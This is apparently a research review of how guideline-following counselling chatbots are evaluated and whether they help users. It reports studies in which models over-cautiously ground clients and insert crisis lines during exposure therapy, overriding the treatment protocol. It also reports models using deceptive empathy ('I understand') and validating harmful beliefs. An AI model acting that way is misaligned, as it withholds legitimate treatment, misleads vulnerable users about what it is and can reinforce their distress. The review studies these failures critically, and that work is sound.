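Judge models do better when they work from an established clinical scale with a description of each level. TherapyGym includes 116 simulated CBT conversations for testing judges, each ten messages long, with 993 ratings by two practitioners. The scale covers 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and collaborating with the client.

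On nine skills, the best judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The practitioners' average correlation with each other on the same nine skills was only slightly higher, at about 0.61. Their average across all 11 skills was 0.58, but that includes two skills that the researchers dropped because people agreed on them too little. The human figures are rough because both practitioners rated only a fifth of the conversations.

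The choice of judge matters too. When its instructions included examples of each skill, Claude 3.7 scored 0.55 for agreement with practitioners on understanding the client. With the same examples, OpenAI's o3-mini, the successor to the model ESC-Judge uses, scored −0.13, so its ranking was essentially unrelated to the practitioners'.

In TherapyGym, too, three judge models gave different scores, but all of them rated the trained Qwen model above the untrained one. Each judge scored the same 30 conversations from each model. The average rose from 0.19 to 0.59 with Claude 3.7, from 0.44 to 0.76 with o3-mini and from 0.31 to 0.79 with DeepSeek-R1. Using o3-mini for the untrained model and Claude for the trained one would have shown a rise of only 0.15. The judges may have agreed on which model was better, unlike in Kiuchi's study, because the difference was very large and because the average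 came from nine specific skills, not one general impression.

The TherapyGym judge could distinguish good counselling from bad in 133 sessions led by human clinicians, taken from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing transcripts. Given a random pair of sessions, one labelled high quality by the dataset's creators and one labelled low, the judge would score the better one higher about 93% of the time. Because it rated these motivational interviewing sessions on a CBT scale, its scores probably reflected general skill as well as adherence to CBT.

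The same judge also flags safety failures, such as not responding to a crisis. It caught 61 of the 71 failures that the practitioners had marked, but raised 68 false alarms. It is reasonable to use the judge to choose which conversations a person should read, but its flags are a poor basis for reporting how often an agent is unsafe.

These results are fairly typical. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Correlations for open-ended counselling tended to be at the lower end. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.53 with experts' overall impressions. It leaves the problem of getting the level of the scores right for future work.

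*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which judge models rated the working relationship between counsellor and client in 859 real therapy sessions conducted by text. Giving the judges detailed scoring guidelines raised their average correlation with human raters by 24%.

Single replies may also be easier to judge than whole sessions. The two judge models that Chi and colleagues used to score first replies had kappas of .63 to .72 with the average of two experts. The experts' kappas with each other ranged from .40 for endorsing to .80 for soothing. (It's easier to agree with an average than with one person, so this doesn't mean the judges beat the experts at endorsing.)

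### Yes-or-no questions about real therapy

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) examines whether therapists did what the manual prescribes in hour-long CBT sessions with people who had schizophrenia or a related condition. Supervisors mark each of the checklist's 60 items as appropriately included, appropriately left out, or wrongly left out. The first two count as following the manual, so therapists get credit for restraint, which ESC-Judge's judge had trouble recognising.

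Two supervisors rated 30 sessions between them. On the ten that both rated, they agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers' preferred judge, Qwen3.5-9B, had a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors, and the highest for any model was 0.50. The judges agreed moderately well with the supervisors, but clearly less than the supervisors agreed with each other.

Qwen did best when it answered six questions at a time and had to find evidence in the transcript before answering each one. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to items the therapist followed and items they missed, was 0.72 with this method and 0.61 when it answered all 60 questions at once. Splitting up the questions didn't help the larger Gemma model, but finding evidence first did. When Gemma answered first and explained afterwards, it overestimated how often therapists followed the manual by 24 to 28 percentage points. When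 it found evidence first and also criticised its own answers, the error fell to 8 to 12 points.

Pillai and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles running one model with two prompts. In a separate trial, a single therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive contact. Qwen scored 102 of these sessions and gave the CBT sessions higher averages on all five specific CBT skills. The difference was reliable for every skill except guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions and is something a good supportive therapist may do anyway.

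The judge's scores also changed when the therapists moved on to a new part of the manual, which calls for social skills training in weeks 7 and 8. The average score for that training rose from 1.30 out of 6 in the earlier weeks to 3.22 in those two. This rise would be unlikely if the judge only rewarded a warm or professional manner.

### Pairs, scores or counts?

Asking a judge model to choose between two transcripts avoids the problem of generous scores, because the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. But the verdict only ranks the two agents, so it doesn't show whether either one followed the guideline.

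Choosing can also be difficult when both options are good. Pillai and colleagues had a model write feedback for therapists in two ways and asked three mental health experts which version was better. The experts' kappa was 0.15 for how actionable the feedback was and about zero for how clear it was. Two judge models agreed with each other much more, at 0.48 and 0.45. Agreement between judge models therefore doesn't show that they are right, since they may share a preference that experts don't. When the experts scored the two versions separately, both averaged 4.62 out of 5 for being actionable, which pairwise choices could not have shown.

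Scoring each agent separately can show that both are good or that both are bad, but how high the scores are depends heavily on the judge. Yes-or-no items are more concrete, though a therapist can satisfy "set an agenda" by doing it once.

Counting what the agent does in each message gives the most direct evidence of adherence, but the counts depend on the labeller's accuracy, and BOLT's labeller was fairly error-prone. The counts also can't show whether a reflection was accurate or a question was welcome. The table compares the methods, but their agreement figures can't be ranked because they use different measures.

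| Method | Example | Agreement with people | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two transcripts | Madani and Srihari | Same winner in 58% to 91% of cases, by skill | Whether either agent followed the guideline well |
| Score on a scale | *TherapyGym* | Rank correlation of 0.56 | A level that holds for other judges |
| Yes-or-no items | Pillai and colleagues | Kappa of 0.46 | How often the agent did it |
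| Count of labelled behaviours | BOLT | Macro-F1 of 57.7% | Whether it suited the person |

To test whether a chatbot follows a guideline, I would count behaviours to measure adherence and use pairwise choices on specific skills to compare quality. I would avoid using a single overall score.

Whichever method researchers choose, they can correct a judge's errors by having experts rate some of the conversations. Pillai and colleagues used a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

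corrected average = judge's average on the unrated sessions + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the rated sessions

A comparison of prompts needs a separate correction for each prompt. Suppose GPT-5.5 scored hundreds of new sessions with Kiuchi's two prompts and again gave averages of 4.61 for the one-line prompt and 4.14 for the structured one. Subtracting its average error across both prompts, 1.57 points, from each score would leave the one-line prompt ahead by 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's own error, 2.22 for the one-line prompt and 0.92 for the structured one, would put the structured prompt ahead by 0.83. These corrections are rough because experts rated only six sessions per prompt, so a real test would need them to rate considerably more.

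## Does following the guideline make the support better or safer?

No published trial appears to have compared outcomes for real help-seekers using the same model with and without a counselling guideline. The closest evidence comes from human therapy, where how closely a therapist follows the manual barely predicts how well the patient will do, and how skilfully the therapist works predicts it only slightly better.

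### Adherence and outcome in human therapy

In 2010, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber pooled earlier studies in which raters scored therapists' sessions for adherence and competence and researchers measured patients' progress. The correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, updated the analysis with 62 studies and also looked at "integrity", which combines adherence and competence with keeping the therapy distinct from other approaches.

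| What the raters scored | Correlation with outcome (95% interval) | Allowing for differences between therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) |

If half of all patients recovered and half had a therapist who followed the manual closely, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that 53% of the patients with those therapists recovered, compared with 47% of the others. If patients were instead split equally by their therapist's competence, a correlation of 0.17 would mean recovery rates of 58.5% for those with the more competent therapists and 41.5% for the others.

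The last column matters because some therapists get better results than others whatever method they use. A warm, persuasive therapist may impress both raters and patients, which would make competence look more useful than it is. In studies that allowed for this, the correlation for competence nearly vanished, but that estimate comes from only seven samples, and its interval is wide enough to include the original 0.17. The integrity figures come from even fewer samples, four in one column and three in the other.

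Results also vary widely around the averages. Competence was most strongly linked to better outcomes in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety, but it was linked to worse outcomes in emotion-focused therapy and in treatment for addiction. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) found that more competent therapists got better results on both of its outcome scales. In therapy for children and adolescents, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a small but reliable correlation with outcome for adherence (0.096) and no reliable one for competence, the reverse of the pattern in adults.

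The alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on what they are doing, predicts outcome better than any of these. Fluckiger (2018) found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome across 295 studies, or 64% against 36% in the example above. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet. Experts rated GPT-4-turbo much higher for partnership and empathy when it had Kiuchi's structured prompt, so the alliance findings give guideline prompts a little indirect support. But an expert reading a transcript may see a partnership that the client doesn't feel, and nobody knows whether a bond with a chatbot predicts recovery in the same way.

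### Why a weak correlation doesn't make a method useless

The studies of adherence mostly compare therapists who all use the method. Clinical trials train their therapists, supervise them and check recordings of their sessions, so hardly anyone ignores the manual. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for young people with anxiety disorders, the therapists' average adherence ranged from 3.83 to 5.43, above the 3.0 minimum for adequate adherence. The study therefore can't show what would have happened to patients whose therapists didn't follow the method at all.

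A narrow range of scores shrinks a correlation. If the relationship is a straight line, the correlation in the trial will be

r(trial) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where r is the correlation among all therapists and u is the spread of adherence scores in the trial divided by the spread among all therapists. Suppose that r is 0.30 and the trial's therapists vary only a third as much as therapists in general. The trial would then find a correlation of about 0.10, even though adherence mattered a good deal.

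Power and colleagues suspect that this happened in many of their studies and that the true correlations are larger in routine care. Raters also heard only 32% of the sessions on average, which adds noise and further weakens the correlations.

The difference between an agent with a guideline and one without could be much larger than the difference between two supervised therapists. GPT-4 without a counselling method offered solutions more often than even the poor human therapists in BOLT. The human correlations may therefore understate the effect of a prompt, but they are not evidence that the effect is large.

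Good therapists also depart from the manual on purpose. *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* describes responsiveness as trying to do the right thing at the right time for the particular client. For example, a man in CBT might say that the worksheets remind him of a teacher who thought he was stupid. If his therapist puts the worksheet away and asks about the teacher, a rater would mark her down for adherence, though she may have kept him from quitting. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* similarly advises that a therapist may often need to leave the treatment plan for a while when the alliance is under strain.

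Patients who are easy to treat bias the correlation in the opposite direction. A patient who is already improving fills in every worksheet, which lets her therapist cover the whole manual and score well for adherence. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* points out that patients can influence how a therapist behaves, so raters need several sessions to judge competence reliably. An average correlation near zero could therefore come from a method that helps some patients and hinders others.

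There is some evidence that following a treatment manual closely doesn't always help. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)* reviews research in which close adherence was associated with worse outcomes when the therapeutic alliance was poor. In one study of panic disorder, following the manual was unhelpful for patients who weren't ready to change and made no difference for those who were more motivated.

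Rigid adherence to a guideline seems riskiest for people who distrust the helper or don't want to change yet, and most simulated help-seekers are nothing like them. A human therapist can notice the strain and drop the plan, but a chatbot will do so only if its prompt allows it and it recognises when to.

### Fifteen risks under CBT prompts

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observed seven peer counsellors with CBT training as they tried to write such prompts for GPT, Llama and Claude models from May 2023 to October 2024. The counsellors tested the prompts by bringing their own problems to the models in 110 "self-counselling" sessions, revised them as they went, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong.

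The researchers then took 27 public transcripts of people talking with human peer counsellors and had a prompted model write the counsellor's replies. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results. From these reviews and the counsellors' discussions, the team identified 15 kinds of ethical risk.

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of a method; dismissing the person's lived experience |
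| Poor collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming people for their own distress ("gaslighting") |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot errors; mishandling crises; working beyond its competence; abandoning the person |

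The first risk, rigid use of a method, is the most relevant here. Iftikhar and colleagues call it "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility". In several sessions, the model repeatedly labelled completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, the CBT term for seeing things as all good or all bad.

A client might say, "If I don't get this promotion, I'm a failure," which is a fair case of black-and-white thinking. If she later says, "My sister hasn't rung since the funeral," and the agent calls that black-and-white thinking too, it has mistaken a loss for an error of reasoning. The agent would still get credit both times on a checklist item for identifying a thinking pattern.

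But many of the other risks come from following the method too little. Good CBT relies on guided discovery, yet the models lectured people and gave them solutions without asking for context. One peer counsellor complained that the model kept offering unneeded advice. So the models could use CBT's vocabulary rigidly while neglecting its collaborative part, and telling them to follow CBT more strictly might have made them more collaborative but also more rigid.

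In one session, all three psychologists disagreed with a reply that many guidelines would encourage. A client felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The model acknowledged her pain and said it was a heavy thing to carry alone. The psychologists thought this reply reinforced a harmful belief instead of challenging it. But in Hill's exploration stage, a helper is supposed to reflect feelings before questioning anything. Whether the reply was a mistake depends partly on what the model would have said next and on whether the client took the acknowledgement as agreement.

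"Deceptive empathy" is a similar problem. The practitioners objected to phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" because a model has no self that could understand anyone. An instruction to use empathic language, like the one in ESC-Judge's Hill prompt, would encourage these phrases. A developer could avoid most of the problem by asking for reflections that describe only the person, such as "That sounds exhausting", which makes no claim about the model's feelings.

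The study shows that these risks remained under the prompts, but it can't show that the prompts caused them, because nobody ran the same models without a prompt. Without one, GPT-4 might have mislabelled fewer thoughts but lectured even more. The study is also qualitative, so it describes kinds of failure without measuring how common each one is. All the models are now old. In the 27 simulated sessions, the clients were answering a human counsellor rather than the model, so the model had no chance to correct a misunderstanding.

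### When the protocol asks for distress

Most counselling guidelines call for gentleness, which agents tend to show anyway. Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, is harder for an agent to follow because the therapist has to let the client's distress continue while they relive the memory, so that they can learn to bear it.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions. In one, a client is reliving a car crash, facing the oncoming traffic and shaking. The reference reply from a protocol-trained baseline is "SUDS level?", which asks the client to rate their distress and keeps them in the memory. Qwen 3.5 122B instead told the client they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded similarly and added a crisis line.

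Three judge models scored each reply on whether it acknowledged the client's distress, whether it was therapeutically appropriate, and whether it followed the current phase of the protocol. The models' overall averages for acknowledging distress ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The table shows the other two scores for routine moments and for those labelled "imminent risk".

| Model | Appropriateness: routine → imminent risk | Protocol fidelity: routine → imminent risk |
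|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 → 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 → 0.33 | 0.75 → 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 → 0.22 | 0.39 → 0.06 |

The apparent sharp fall depends on only six of the 250 moments, those labelled "imminent risk". With three judges, each score in that group averages 18 verdicts, so a score of 0.22 means four were favourable. The paper also gives two different sets of figures for these six moments, with Sonnet's appropriateness first reported as 0.72 and then as 0.33 in a later table.

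The imminent-risk label is doubtful. It was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and GPT-5.4 assigned it. But in the printed example, a client is remembering a hostage situation, at the point where the sirens start. Gemini told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene, which a judge called a catastrophic misreading. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake when it labelled the memory an imminent risk. If so, the models did worst when a memory most resembled a live emergency, which is not necessarily when clients were in the most danger.

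The larger group of 175 "crisis-adjacent" moments gives firmer evidence, with appropriateness at 0.90 for Sonnet, 0.62 for Gemini, 0.61 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B. Across all the moments, the judges flagged each of the three weaker models between 139 and 173 times for premature grounding (calling the client's attention back to the present too early), or in roughly a fifth of the verdicts on each model.

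The two judges disagreed a lot about whether the replies were appropriate (kappa = 0.27). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because Opus rated the replies by the standards of exposure therapy and GPT-5.4 rated them as ordinary support. No clinician checked either model's ratings.

### Did the models know the protocol?

The paper doesn't report any instruction telling the four models to follow prolonged exposure. It describes what the judges received, including the reference reply and a rubric, but the models may have had only the conversation. If so, the test shows what models do by default when someone relives a trauma, and calming a person who is shaking and can't speak is a reasonable default. It doesn't show that the models would break a protocol they had been given.

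In the second half of the study, the same models did receive instructions. They worked on 146 CBT exercises, in which they had to question an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. The prompt told them to stay in the therapist's role, use Socratic questions, and leave out crisis resources unless the client expressed imminent danger. All four did well, with overall scores from 0.93 to 0.96.

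The researchers then made 29 of the exercises more serious by adding a line such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to a problem about, say, housework or sleep. Gemini and Qwen responded almost exactly as before. Sonnet still did the exercise, but it often acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm first and checked on the client's safety at the end. Its score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61. GPT-OSS-20B left more exercises unfinished, and its completeness score fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

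The paper says that the models ranked in the same order in both therapies, but its figures contradict this. Sonnet was clearly the best at exposure therapy but had the biggest problem with safety messages in CBT. The judges flagged Gemini's replies for inserting crisis resources 139 times in exposure therapy and never in CBT.

One explanation is that the CBT prompt worked, since it included instructions on when to leave out crisis resources and Gemini left them out in those cases. We can't be sure, because the two tasks differ in many ways and the researchers didn't run the CBT exercises without the prompt. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that safety training makes the exposure failures unavoidable.

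The paper's explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's preferences that was also suspected of causing early advice. This is plausible because such training rewards reassurance and referrals to help, but the study didn't compare any model before and after safety training. GPT-OSS-20B's unfinished exercises are especially weak evidence, because the model had already left 8% of the ordinary exercises incomplete and may just be less capable.

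A direct test would be to run each model on the 250 exposure moments twice, once as before and once with a prompt explaining that the client is recalling a past event, that distress is expected, and that the model should ask for a rating and not reassure. If the grounding stopped with the new prompt, the original problem was mostly a missing instruction, whereas trained habits would be the better explanation if it continued.

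### Should an agent follow the protocol or be cautious?

The argument for following the protocol is that caution can remove the part of the treatment that works. The client has to learn that they can bear the memory without anyone stepping in. An agent that steps in every time puts the client through the distress of remembering but ends the exercise before it can help. Giving a crisis number in the middle of a planned exercise may also make the client think something has gone wrong.

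However, the protocol assumes a therapist who has met the client, prepared them for the exercise and can tell whether they are coping. An agent usually has only the text. It may not know whether a clinician planned the session, whether the person is alone, or whether "he's at the door" describes a memory or something happening now.

Part of the disagreement is about how likely real danger is. Let p be the chance that the person is in danger now, H the harm of missing it, and C the harm of interrupting for no reason. Interrupting does less expected harm when

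p > C / (C + H)

If missing a real emergency is 100 times as bad as interrupting needlessly, the agent should interrupt whenever the probability of a real emergency is above about 1%. The probability may be lower than that in an exercise that a clinician has set up with a well-prepared client, and may often be higher on a public app where anyone can type anything. The harm from interrupting also adds up, since an agent that interrupts every session makes the treatment pointless.

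This is why Sonnet's lower score in the CBT exercises isn't obviously a failure. Its prompt ruled out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. But when a client mentions thoughts of self-harm and then a problem with housework, the thoughts of self-harm are more urgent, and many therapists would ask about them. An agent could get full marks on the study's measure of safety interference by saying nothing about self-harm and helping the client think differently about the housework.

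The psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study would probably side with Sonnet. Caution can also fail people if it amounts to ending the conversation. In one of the study's sessions, a client who had talked about rejection said that days like this felt lonely and too depressing. The model replied that it couldn't help and that the client should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. One psychologist called this further rejection and wanted the model to give a crisis line number, with compassion, and explain the limits of what it could do.

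For most emotional-support agents, the conflict is smaller than it is in exposure therapy. When a help-seeker mentions self-harm, asking about it directly and with care serves both exploration and caution. Yang and colleagues' agent instead asked about ways to relax, which served neither. A guideline prompt can specify which signs should make the agent set the method aside and what it should do then, so that the priority between instructions isn't left to the model.

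### Have real people benefited?

Several experiments vary the prompt without measuring the effect on users. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), for example, tests six models with three system prompts and 80 messages about problems such as loneliness and substance use. Some of the messages ask for help with something harmful. A judge model scores the 1,440 replies. Another model wrote the messages, so the experiment had no users whose wellbeing it could measure.

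The closest trial with real people is a pilot by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three groups and analysed data from 147 of them. One group used ChatMind, an app whose prompts follow solution-focused therapy, a brief method that focuses on goals and small next steps. Another used ordinary ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o. The third only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

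Compared with using no chatbot, depression scores improved by an extra 2.67 points with ChatMind and 2.47 points with ChatGPT, on a scale from 0 to 27. Neither difference reached the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest improvement that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a reliable effect on anxiety or well-being.

ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.19 points, with a 95% interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from the therapy method unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because the interval includes differences nearly as big as the whole effect of either chatbot.

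Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the prompt, because ChatMind was a separate app with structured sessions and its own software design. The ChatGPT group also had some guidance, since the researchers told them to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to an AI therapist. In the ChatMind group, 39% finished all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, though the app tracked ChatMind sessions while ChatGPT users confirmed their own. ChatMind users may have found the structured sessions repetitive or disliked having to enter a promo code. Tests of guidelines should measure how many people keep using the chatbot, because a method can't help people who stop using it.

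Larger bodies of evidence cover whether chatbots help overall, not whether following a guideline makes them better or safer. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of CBT chatbots against control groups. Depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, while anxiety hardly changed across eight. These results suggest that some CBT chatbots help with depression, but they don't show that the CBT is the reason. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ordinary ChatGPT with no therapy prompt had an effect of 0.44.

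*New Doc on the Block* reviewed 15 studies of AI systems for motivational interviewing, only five of which reported direct behavioural outcomes. In one of the five, smokers who used a motivational interviewing chatbot had stronger intentions to quit than those who used a neutral one. That comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the method, but many people who intend to quit don't. It would be evidence about a guideline prompt only if both chatbots ran on the same language model.

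A trial of the prompt alone would be fairly simple to design, but it would need many participants. Both groups would use the same app, model and emergency rules, and only one group's agent would have the guideline. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about 15.7 / d² people per group. For a difference of 0.2, or about 1.1 points on the depression scale in Kuta and colleagues' trial, that is roughly 390 people per group. Only 92 of their 147 participants completed the final questionnaire. With the same dropout, a new trial would have to recruit about 1,250 people in total.

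A study of whether following the guideline improves support should also track participants for longer than three weeks. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials in which the benefits for depression and anxiety peaked at around eight weeks and had largely disappeared three months after treatment.
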